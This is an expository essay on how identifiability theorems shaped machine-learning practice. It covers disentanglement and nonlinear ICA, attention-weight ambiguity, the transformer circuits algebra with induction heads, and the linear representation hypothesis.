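Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows that independence is not enough to identify the underlying factors. For two or more independent factors *z* with any continuous distribution, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* such that *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*, although every coordinate of *f*(*z*) depends on every factor (∂*f*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ ≠ 0 for all *i* and *j*, almost everywhere). If the factors are normal, a rotation can serve as *f*. Rotating uniform factors would change their distribution, so the proof makes them normal before rotating them.

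Suppose that size and brightness are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that an object has size 0.9 and brightness 0.5.

1. Replace each factor by its cumulative probability, the chance of a value no higher than the one observed. The result is always uniform between 0 and 1. These factors already are, so the object stays at (0.9, 0.5).
2. Turn each uniform variable into a standard normal one by finding the point on the bell curve with that cumulative probability. The object moves to (1.28, 0).
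3. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives two new independent standard normals. The object moves to (0.91, 0.91).
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1. The object ends at (0.82, 0.82).

Across all objects, the new coordinates are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but each is a blend of size and brightness. If the object shrinks to size 0.5, the new coordinates become (0.5, 0.5). If it brightens to 0.9 instead, they become (0.5, 0.97). Either change moves both coordinates. Other rotations give other blends, so there are infinitely many.

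For any decoder that draws images from size and brightness, a second decoder could take the blended coordinates, undo the four steps and draw the same images equally often. A method given only the images cannot determine which decoder made them, so its code must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two. Classical independent component analysis (ICA) avoids this problem because it allows only linear mixing, and a linear decoder cannot undo the warping in steps 2 and 4 as a neural network can.

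The theorem does not rule out success on real images. It covers arbitrary ways of generating data, and the real world may be simpler. Networks also have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies toward some solutions over others. A network biased toward the decoder without the warping could find size and brightness. Locatello and colleagues showed that success requires both a bias in the method that singles out one solution and suitable structure in the data that makes this solution the right one. A penalty on dependence can't supply that bias, because both codes have independent coordinates.

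### Twelve thousand models

The theorem left open whether the existing methods happened to have the right biases for the existing datasets. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained each of the six methods at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting, on seven image datasets. The resulting 12,600 models took about two and a half years of computing time on a single graphics processor. Most of the images were synthetic, such as simple shapes on a plain background or on patches of Munch's *The Scream*. The true factors were known, so the researchers could score every model on six measures of disentanglement.

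On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases, a lucky run with a bad setting scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

Anyone with unlabelled data would therefore need a way to recognise the good runs. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. The researchers also tried choosing a setting on a labelled dataset and applying it to another. The transferred setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials, or 54.9% when the measure of disentanglement also changed, compared with about 50% expected from choosing at random.

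Stronger penalties made the values sampled from the encoder's distributions less correlated, as the penalties' designers intended. But researchers normally use the means of those distributions as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples.

One would expect results to vary between seeds if many different codes fit the images equally well. Poor optimisation could also cause this variation, so the experiment doesn't prove that the theorem's mechanism was at work. It does counter the objection that impossibility theorems concern only contrived cases, because the methods were unreliable on the standard benchmarks they were designed for.

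### The version from 1999

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that nobody can recover independent sources from their mixtures if the mixing can be any nonlinear function. Locatello and colleagues credited them and described their own theorem as "perhaps unsurprisingly" true. They considered its main novelty to be the explicit construction of completely entangled codes. The designers of the β-VAE could therefore have known in 2017 that independent coordinates were not enough for disentanglement.

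One likely reason they carried on despite the older result is that it belonged to the literature on separating mixed signals, which many people working on images may not have read. Another is that it left room for practical success, and a designer who reported the best of several runs could show that a good model existed without showing how to find it. However, *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) warned that in general nothing guarantees that a model will disentangle every factor. Its method used pairs of images in which the changed attribute was known, such as the viewpoint in a stereo pair.

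Researchers in nonlinear ICA had spent years looking for ways around their own theorem. In 2016 Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka showed that the order of the data in time can make the sources identifiable. In May 2018, some months before the new theorem, *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) extended the approach to other side information.

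### Pairs, labels and side information

The methods that followed the theorem use additional data to rule out the blends. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) introduced the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. It came out of the nonlinear ICA work, and one of its designers, Diederik Kingma, had co-invented the VAE. The iVAE needs an extra observed variable *u* for each example, such as a class label or the time of recording. The factors must be independent once *u* is known, and their distribution must change with *u*.

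A small example shows why this helps. Suppose *X* and *Y* are independent normal variables, both with variance 1 in the morning. Their 45-degree blends are then also independent normal variables with variance 1, so the data can't distinguish the two pairs. In the afternoon the variance of *X* rises to 4. The blends now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so requiring independence at both times rules them out. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, the factors are identifiable up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. If only the averages change with *u*, the recovered factors can still be linear blends of the true ones.

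Weak supervision uses hints that are easier to get than full labels. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (Chen and Batmanghelich, 2019), the user says whether two examples are alike in the factor of interest. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) works out which hints are sufficient for disentanglement, which it splits into two conditions. If the factor is size, for example, a coordinate is consistent with size if the size never changes while the coordinate is fixed, and it is restricted to size if moving it changes nothing else. Some common hints guarantee only one of these conditions, but the paper gives rules for when several hints together guarantee both.

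The method in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) needs only pairs of images that differ in some factors but share the rest, such as two nearby frames of a video, without labels for which factors changed. If only the size changes between two frames, a disentangled code changes in one coordinate, while a blended code changes in several. The paper proves that such pairs make the factors identifiable when the number of changed factors is known, given some conditions on which factors change together.

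In practice the number is unknown, so their algorithm estimates it. It encodes both images and measures how much each coordinate's distribution has moved. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest movement and averages every coordinate below the threshold across the two images. If three coordinates have moved by 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.55, so the first two count as unchanged. They trained over 15,000 models on five datasets, one of which had real images of a robot arm. The method reliably learned disentangled codes, and the researchers could choose good models without consulting the true factors.

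### Whether the theorem was the reason

The openings of these papers give different reasons for the work. The table also includes *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), which set the agenda for a successor field.

| Paper | Reason given at the start |
|---|---|
| Chen and Batmanghelich, June 2019 | Without supervision nothing guarantees recovery of the factors, with a reference to the 2018 paper |
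| Khemakhem and colleagues, July 2019 | The impossibility result of 1999; the 2018 paper appears only as experimental evidence |
| Shu and colleagues, October 2019 | The 2018 experiments, which showed that existing methods are brittle and need labels for tuning |
| Locatello, Poole and colleagues, February 2020 | The 2018 theorem, together with the variation between training runs |
| Schölkopf and colleagues, February 2021 | Robustness when conditions change, and knowledge that carries over to new tasks |

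Only the 2020 paper explicitly calls the 2018 theorem an impossibility result, and the two papers share a first author. For at least one group, the experiment was a more prominent reason than the theorem. The β-VAE and its variants also appeared long after the 1999 theorem, which is good evidence that a proof alone was not enough.

With only the experiment, though, researchers who learned that six penalties were unreliable might well have tried to invent a seventh. The theorem shows that no penalty on dependence can guarantee success, so anyone who wants a guarantee has to change the data or the assumptions. So while the experiment probably did more to discredit the old methods, the two theorems probably did more to determine what people built next. Locatello, Poole and colleagues say that their proof motivated the setting they studied and informed the design of their algorithms.

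The change of direction was also partly a return to an earlier approach. Locatello, Poole and colleagues write that the focus "shifted back" to weak supervision, which much of the work before 2017 had used in some form. The new methods differed in that they came with proofs of identifiability. This is still a much stronger case of theory redirecting practice than anything in the history of SHAP. The dates fit, what people built changed, and some of the builders cited the theorem as their reason at the time. But an experiment also contributed to the change, and many of the builders were theorists.

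### Causal factors and a box of light

Disentanglement assumes that factors are independent, but in the real world they often cause one another. The position of the sun, for example, affects both the brightness of a scene and the length of its shadows. Causal representation learning drops the assumption of independence and tries to recover both the factors and the causal relations between them. Schölkopf and colleagues hoped that a system with such a representation would keep working when conditions changed. The field has since produced many identifiability theorems, most of them presented with a method. Designers usually tested their methods on synthetic data they had generated to satisfy their own assumptions.

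Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a real device instead, a closed tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. Its five inputs are the levels of red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The physics is simple and well understood, and an ordinary network trained with labels could read all five inputs from the images. The researchers tested one method from each of three families, and none consistently recovered the inputs.

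The first method uses data from experiments in which someone intervenes on one factor at a time. The correlation between its recovered factors and the true ones should have been close to 1, but it was 0.285. The second method looks for factors shared by different instruments. It found the lamp's colours but missed the filter angles, even when one instrument measured the angle almost perfectly. The third, CITRIS, uses sequences in time. Each recovered factor should have predicted its own true factor with a score near 1, but the average was 0.092.

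Gamella and colleagues then replaced the device with a noise-free simulator. The first method's score rose to 0.891, which suggests that camera noise had violated its assumption that the same inputs always give the same image. The other two methods did about as badly as before. The optimisation, the network architecture or the limited amount of data may have caused this, but the researchers could not tell which. They had searched over many settings, reproduced the original synthetic experiments and asked the methods' designers for help. After discussions with Locatello and colleagues, they issued corrections, mainly to clarify that different inputs to the tunnel do give different images.

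Three methods are a small sample, and they were chosen partly for having usable code. Still, it is a bad sign that methods with guarantees fail on a system as simple as a lamp and two filters. Gamella and colleagues observe that the field has mostly responded to its lack of applications by proving theorems under weaker assumptions. They think the theory is already quite advanced and that robust implementation deserves as much effort.

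Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) made a related argument about self-supervised learning, in which networks learn from unlabelled data. Their position paper at the same conference, *An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research*, points out that most identifiability results assume infinite data and perfectly completed training. The main example is SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to give similar codes to two altered copies of a picture. Its designers did not use identifiability theory. In 2021 theorists proved that SimCLR recovers the underlying factors, but under assumptions that do not fit heavy cropping, one of the alterations that matter most in practice. The paper calls for a theory that covers finite data, the course of training and the choice of architecture, but so far this is only a research plan.

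### Doubtful scores and a return to unlabelled data

The scores used in this literature also need checking. The first method in the light-tunnel test was judged by the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each true factor with the coordinate that matches it best and averages the correlations. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested this and other common measures on artificial codes whose quality they knew. When the true factors were strongly correlated, the coefficient reached 0.97 for an entangled code. It also gave a perfect score to codes that had dropped most of the factors, because it leaves out factors that have no matching coordinate. It reached 0.83 for pure noise when there was one coordinate for every two samples, because with so many coordinates some correlate with the factors by chance.

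Every measure Joshi and colleagues examined failed in at least one common setting. They constructed the codes rather than learning them, so it is unclear how many published results are affected. The factors in the light tunnel were correlated, which may have inflated the score of 0.891 on simulated data, but inflated scores cannot explain the failure on real data. The problem with noise matters more for large language models, whose activations have thousands of coordinates. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting a random code's score alongside the real code's score.

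Locatello returned to unsupervised learning in 2026 as a co-author of Nelson, Fumero and colleagues' *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. The paper distinguishes between getting the same code in every training run and getting the code that matches the true factors, and it allows a small error in both. Suppose that a decoder never stretches or shrinks small distances by more than a factor of 1 + *L*. Two runs with the same outputs then have the same code up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2*L* + *L*²). That expression is 0 when *L* = 0, about 0.14 when *L* = 0.01 and about 0.46 when *L* = 0.1. If the real process that generates the images also keeps within this limit on distances, and the factors are independent and not normally distributed, then classical linear ICA can find the remaining rotation and nearly recover the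 factors.

This doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, because the new assumption excludes the warping that the theorem's proof depends on. In the example of size and brightness, shrinking the object from 0.9 to 0.5 and brightening it from 0.5 to 0.9 are both steps of length 0.4. In the blended coordinates, their lengths are about 0.45 and 0.35, so the two decoders can't both preserve distances. The assumption is the kind of inductive bias that the 2018 paper asked researchers to state.

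The resulting method is to train a plain autoencoder and then run linear ICA on its codes. On four benchmark datasets, it scored 0.65 on average for keeping factors in separate coordinates, against 0.59 for the β-VAE and 0.39 for the autoencoder alone. But Nelson and colleagues followed the benchmark's practice of using the true factors to select the best models, so these results do not solve the selection problem from 2018. They also applied ICA to a large network trained on microscope images of cells, where it helped classifiers detect genetic changes in new batches. For the gene MTOR, the average score rose from 0.663 to 0.705 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, although a simpler rescaling of the codes had already reached 0.690. The researchers say their main limitation is that the assumption about distances is difficult to test on real data.

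## Attention weights and the algebra of attention heads

Language models are not trained to have disentangled codes, but most contain attention heads, which look readable anyway. Few people acted on a proof that attention weights are ambiguous, but the exact algebra of attention heads became part of how researchers study language models.

A language model keeps a vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. An attention head updates the vector at one position with information from other positions. It gives the positions positive weights that add up to 1 and sums their "value vectors" in those proportions. In "the blue door opened", a head updating the vector at "opened" might give the four words weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.05. Researchers would say the head attends mainly to "door".

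By 2018 it was common to colour words by attention weight and present the picture as the reason for the model's output. A much-quoted line from 2016 described attention as "an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the habit of treating attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their main networks were bidirectional LSTMs, an older design that reads a text word by word in both directions, with one attention layer on top. In one example, a network gave a film review a score of 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative, and its weights highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for very different weights that left the output nearly unchanged. They found a set that highlighted "was", and the score was still 0.01. Randomly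 shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

They found such alternatives for many examples in most of their datasets. The weights also agreed only loosely with gradients. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with the LSTM and about 0.65 with a simple network that processes each word separately. They suspected that the LSTM weakened the agreement because its vector at "waste" already contains information about the neighbouring words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran similar experiments and reached the milder conclusion that attention "noisily predicts" which inputs matter.

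Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raised two main objections to Jain and Wallace. First, a network computes its attention weights with trained parameters, but Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each review, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would produce the alternatives. Second, a film review averages 179 tokens but the output is a single number, so one would expect many sets of weights to give the same output, and the weights could still be *an* explanation without being the only one.

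Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while using different weights. They succeeded, although their weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. To check whether the new weights were equally informative, they tested them in a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones. So the original weights contained information about which words mattered. But Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that alternative weights exist, and that this should worry anyone who wants a single true explanation of a decision.

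### More weights than dimensions

In the same month as that reply, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) posted *On Identifiability in Transformers*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020. The paper proves a result about transformers, the design behind modern language models. If a text has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions, someone who knows a head's output and its value vectors generally cannot work out its attention weights.

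Suppose that a text has 128 tokens and the head's value vectors have 64 dimensions. The output at one position is *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*₁₂₈*v*₁₂₈, where the *a*'s are weights and the *v*'s are value vectors. A change δ in the weights leaves the output alone if

δ₁*v*₁ + … + δ₁₂₈*v*₁₂₈ = 0.

This gives one equation per dimension, so there are 64 equations in 128 unknowns, and the weights can change in at least 128 − 64 = 64 independent directions without changing the output. These directions span the null space. The new weights must also add up to 1, which adds the equation δ₁ + … + δ₁₂₈ = 0 and leaves at least 63 directions. The weights must stay positive too, but they all start positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed. Infinitely many valid sets of weights therefore produce exactly the same output. With 512 tokens, there are at least 447 free directions.

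For example, if a head has one-dimensional values and three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3, the attention weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that lies in the null space and called the rest effective attention. In the small example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers still give an output of 2, but they don't add up to 1, and in other cases some are negative. In BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, many heads in the middle layers put a lot of weight on a marker that separates sentences. That peak disappeared from the effective attention, so it had no effect on those heads' outputs.

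In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out a gap in the proof. A head computes its weights from two other sets of vectors, queries and keys, whose limited size restricts the weights it can produce. The head may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternative weights in the proof. This is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that weights are more identifiable than the proof suggests but can still be ambiguous. They designed a transformer with longer value vectors to fix this ambiguity, and it classified text about as well as the standard one on ten datasets.

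### What became of effective attention

A few researchers took up the idea. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared raw and effective attention in BERT on five language tasks. In the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the estimated share of attention maps dominated by vertical stripes, a sign of attention to marker tokens, was 27.9% with raw attention and 11.5% with effective attention. They recommended effective attention but noted that it is slow to compute, because each of BERT's 144 heads needs a separate matrix decomposition, and that a faster method might do the same job.

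Goro Kobayashi and colleagues introduced the method that needs less computation in 2020. It multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, so a large weight on a tiny vector counts for little. It also makes the separator look less important, and it seems to have stayed in use longer. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) uses it to look for passages that a language model has made up.

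Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, revived Brunner and colleagues' approach with a different projection, which keeps the sum of the weights at 1. They also wrongly claimed that the projected weights are never negative. With values 1, 2 and 3 and attention weights (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), their projection gives about (−0.09, 0.33, 0.76).

Other researchers kept using raw weights. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes the 2019 dispute, sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter, and uses attention scores to show which sentences of a legal case matter, though it sensibly checks the scores by deleting the top-scoring sentences and seeing whether the prediction changes.

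Jain and Wallace's experiments had more influence than Brunner and colleagues' proof. *Order in the Court* (2021) credits Jain and Wallace's critique with inspiring a series of attempts to make attention-based explanations more faithful, and lists Brunner and colleagues' projection as one of them. Brunner and colleagues presented their proof as support for the earlier experiments. It explained a known problem, but there is little sign that it changed what people built.

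### Splitting a head in two

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in Olah's group at Anthropic, wanted to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, they began with attention-only transformers with one or two layers.

Each head has four trained matrices, for queries (*Q*), keys (*K*), values (*V*) and output (*O*). Let *x*ᵢ be the vector at the position being updated and *x*ⱼ the vector at another position. Apart from a fixed scaling, the head scores position *j* by

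(*Qx*ᵢ) · (*Kx*ⱼ) = *x*ᵢᵀ(*Q*ᵀ*K*)*x*ⱼ,

and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights *a*ᵢⱼ. The head then adds

Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ(*OV*)*x*ⱼ

to the vector at position *i*. The four matrices appear only in two products. *Q*ᵀ*K*, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and *OV*, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from there. Multiplying out also removes an ambiguity, since you could change *Q* and *K* in compensating ways without affecting anything, but their product would stay the same.

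In a one-layer model, researchers can write both products as tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but researchers can search for the largest ones, which show patterns such as "keep … in" making "mind" more likely. They can also use the tables to predict mistakes. If one head learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay", because its OV circuit depends on "keep" and cannot depend on whether "in" or "at" came later. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors. They also used the eigenvalues of the OV tables to test for copying, where attending to a token makes that token more likely, and 10 of the 12 heads in one model appeared to copy.

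### How two heads continue a repeated pattern

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can read what a head in the first has written. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. It can affect the second head's queries, keys or values, and changes to the keys turned out to matter most.

Suppose a text contains A B … A, and the model should predict B. For example, "blue" (A) appears at positions 2 and 20, and "door" (B) appears at position 3.

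1. A head in the first layer always attends to the previous token. At position 3 it copies information about "blue" into the vector for "door", which now also records what came before it.
2. A head in the second layer works at position 20, where its query represents "blue". Its keys represent each position's *previous* token, so the key at position 3 matches. If a match scores 5 and the other 19 positions score 0, softmax gives position 3 a weight of *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 19), or about 89%.
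3. The OV circuit of the second head copies "door" from position 3 and makes it more likely as the next token.

The second head is called an induction head. In the algebra, its score for position *j* includes the term

*x*ᵢᵀ(*Q*₂ᵀ*K*₂*O*₁*V*₁)*x*ⱼ₋₁,

where the subscripts 1 and 2 on the matrices mark the layers. This term compares the current token with the one *before* position *j*. A one-layer model has no such term. It can learn that "door" often follows "blue" in general, but not that it did so earlier in this text.

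If the mechanism works this way, it should not matter what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The matrices also had the predicted matching and copying properties.

The algebra was exact, but a bug in their software distorted the diagram that showed which heads compose. After they fixed it, they found that two of the induction heads also relied on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

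### Tests in larger models

The algebra is much less useful in full-size transformers, because their MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters and cannot be multiplied out in the same way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, therefore identified induction heads by their behaviour. A head counted if, on repeated random text, it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and made that token more likely to be predicted next.

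"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, to test whether induction heads explain in-context learning. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, and induction heads formed at the same time. An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on geometric average, at the 500th token as at the 50th. One-layer models had neither the jump nor the heads.

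Their best test came from the theory. If one-layer models fail at in-context learning because their keys contain nothing about the previous token, then mixing each key with the one before it should help. When they built models with this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before.

They also removed heads one at a time, and in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. For their largest models, they had mostly correlational evidence. Other forms of composition might appear at the same point in training and also contribute to in-context learning. Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model also did more than literal copying. One matched words across English, French and German, but they could not trace how it worked from the weights.

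### Whether the algebra came first

The algebra of attention heads and the discovery of induction heads probably developed together, although Elhage and colleagues' paper presents the equations first. According to its statement of contributions, the framework grew out of a year of "ongoing conversations and empirical investigation" among four people, and the analysis of the small models drew heavily on earlier experiments. The statement credits Olah with both the framework's foundational ideas and the discovery of induction heads, but doesn't give the order. The algebra explained why two layers were necessary and suggested the test with altered keys, so it did more than describe a result afterward.

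Most of the mathematics was not new either, as the team acknowledged. Yihe Dong and colleagues had already derived the same expansion of a transformer into paths, which they used to study what such networks can express. Elhage and colleagues contributed the idea of using it to interpret particular trained models.

Later researchers kept the parts of the framework that also apply to large models. Because the outputs of the heads in a layer add up, researchers can treat each head as a separate unit and remove or replace its contribution, as in activation patching. By early 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues had described a complex circuit of cooperating heads, and Lawrence Chan and colleagues had examined induction heads with a stricter intervention test. The QK and OV split therefore counts as theory supplying a method, although the theorists and the builders were the same people.

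### Why one was adopted and the other was not

Brunner and colleagues showed that you cannot always recover a head's weights from its output, but researchers rarely need to, because they can read the weights directly from the running model. They should be more concerned that some of the weight has no effect, which Kobayashi and colleagues' method corrects for quickly but approximately. Effective attention is more exact, but someone who wants a heat map has to accept a slower calculation and possibly negative weights.

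The algebra let researchers search the tables for patterns, measure which heads compose, and predict what would happen on random text or in an altered model. It also clarified when attention weights mislead. An induction head's weights show correctly that it copies "door", but not that it found "door" through another head in the layer below. Elhage and colleagues cited the attention dispute and offered their three kinds of composition as a list of ways a simple reading of the weights can fail.

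They could also put their theory to use themselves, since they trained the small models, wrote the software and did the follow-up study. Effective attention, by contrast, could spread only if other people changed how they drew their heat maps.

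## Linear directions, a practice explained after the fact

The algebra of attention heads developed alongside the discoveries it explained, but researchers used the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction for years before anyone proved much about it. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues trained small networks to give each word a vector of numbers, and found that arithmetic on the vectors could solve analogies. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest other word is "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen", as though one direction stood for gender.

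Word-vector arithmetic is less reliable than its famous example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

### From word arithmetic to steering

Researchers who studied larger networks mostly used linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it can find a concept only if the concept lies along a direction. The choice was often practical. When John Hewitt and Christopher Manning recovered grammatical structure from a language model in 2019, they kept their probe linear so that it couldn't learn to parse sentences by itself.

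Researchers rarely gave up on linear probes when one failed. One group used a linear probe on a network trained on moves from the board game Othello to predict whether each square held a black or a white piece, and reached only 62–75% accuracy. When they used a linear probe to predict whether the piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

Steering uses directions to change a model's behaviour. In 2023 Sam Marks and Max Tegmark averaged a model's activations over true statements, did the same for false ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference of means, the steering vector, to the activations during a run pushed the model toward treating a statement as true. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 0), the steering vector would be (2, 1), and the researcher would choose what multiple of it to add. Other researchers soon found a direction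 for refusing harmful requests.

The assumption behind these tools became known as the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They trace the increase to a 2022 paper on toy models by Elhage and colleagues, which stated that networks represent features as directions. (The same assumption underlies sparse autoencoders, which look for many such directions at once.)

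### Explaining the word vectors

The first influential proof concerned word2vec, the software from Mikolov's group. It trains a vector *w* for each word and a vector *c* for each neighbouring word. Training raises the product *w* · *c* for pairs that occur together in the text and lowers it for *k* randomly drawn pairs. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, set the derivative of this objective to zero and found that the best value is

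*w* · *c* = log [P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) P(*c*))] − log *k*.

The first term is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists had long used to measure how much more often two words occur together than by chance. If a pair occurs eight times as often as chance and *k* = 5, the product should be log 8 − log 5, or about 0.47.

The derivation assumes that the vectors are long enough for every product to reach its best value independently. Levy and Goldberg's own vectors were far too short for this, with at most 1,000 numbers each for a vocabulary of 189,533 words. They also used the theorem to build an alternative to word2vec that computes the PMI table, sets negative entries to zero, and compresses the result with standard linear algebra. This method did at least as well as word2vec at judging whether words are similar, but worse on analogies, the task that had made people think of concepts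 as directions.

PMI also suggests why analogies work. Suppose "his" is ten times as likely to appear near "king" as near "queen", and ten times as likely to appear near "man" as near "woman". Then the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" has the same dot product with the vector for "his" as the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". If the dot products also match for most other neighbouring words, the two differences must be nearly equal.

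This argument ignores the error in approximating PMI with short vectors. In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) noted that this error seemed larger than the gap between the right answer to an analogy and the runner-up, so it could have made the arithmetic fail. They modelled a text as generated by a slowly drifting topic vector, with each word's probability proportional to the exponential of the inner product of its vector and the topic vector. They also assumed that word vectors point fairly evenly in all directions. Under these assumptions, the inner product of two word vectors, divided by their dimension, is approximately the PMI. Having far fewer dimensions than words helps to average out the error.

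Arora and colleagues also derived some settings that designers had already found by trial and error. *Analogies Explained* (2019) instead split the gap between "king − man + woman" and "queen" into three kinds of statistical error, whose sum was smallest for "queen". Both papers explained vectors that people were already using.

### Three theorems about language models

Modern language models don't use the same vector for "king" in every sentence, so the earlier proofs don't apply directly. But the models' final step is similar to the setup in those proofs. The model turns a text *x* into a vector *f*(*x*), then gives each possible next token *y* a probability proportional to exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)), where *g*(*y*) is a vector for the token.

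Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked how much two models can differ internally if they give the same probabilities. For any two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂)), so this number must be the same in both models. If the vectors have *M* dimensions, then *M* suitably varied pairs of tokens give *M* linear equations, which are enough to calculate one model's *f*(*x*) from the other's. The two representations are therefore the same up to an invertible matrix *A*:

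*f*′(*x*) = *A f*(*x*).

The proof needs at least *M* + 1 tokens, which is easy to satisfy. Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has about 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions.

If a linear probe can tell French from English in one of these models, some linear probe can do so in the other. But the theorem doesn't show that a concept is linear in either. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes a later result showing that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds in all models with the same outputs or in none of them. Two real models also never have exactly equal outputs, although Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to matching as data and network size grew.

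The matrix *A* is a problem for anyone who compares directions by their angles. If two tokens have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a text has the vector (2, 3), the text's dot products with the tokens are 2 and 3. If the token vectors change to (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the text vector to (2, 1), the dot products are still 2 and 3, so the model predicts the same next token, but the angle between the tokens has gone from 90 to 45 degrees.

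Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to find a meaningful way to measure the angle between concept directions. They separated three claims that people had been calling "linear": that word pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ along the same direction, that a linear probe can measure a concept, and that adding a vector can change it. They defined a concept's direction using pairs that differ only in that concept, with one direction for output words and another for contexts. They proved that the output-word direction gives a linear probe, and that adding the context direction makes the concept more likely without affecting concepts that can vary independently of it.

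To connect the two directions, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* requires independent concepts, such as gender and language, to be at right angles. It also assumes that knowing the gender of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary doesn't help predict its language. Together, these conditions narrow the ways of measuring angles but leave one free parameter per dimension. The paper sets these parameters to 1, without a principle for that choice, which gives the "causal inner product".

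⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Cov(*g*)⁻¹ *v*,

where Cov(*g*) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The theory also offers a new recipe for steering: take the difference between the token vectors for "queen" and "king" and multiply it by Cov(*g*)⁻¹.

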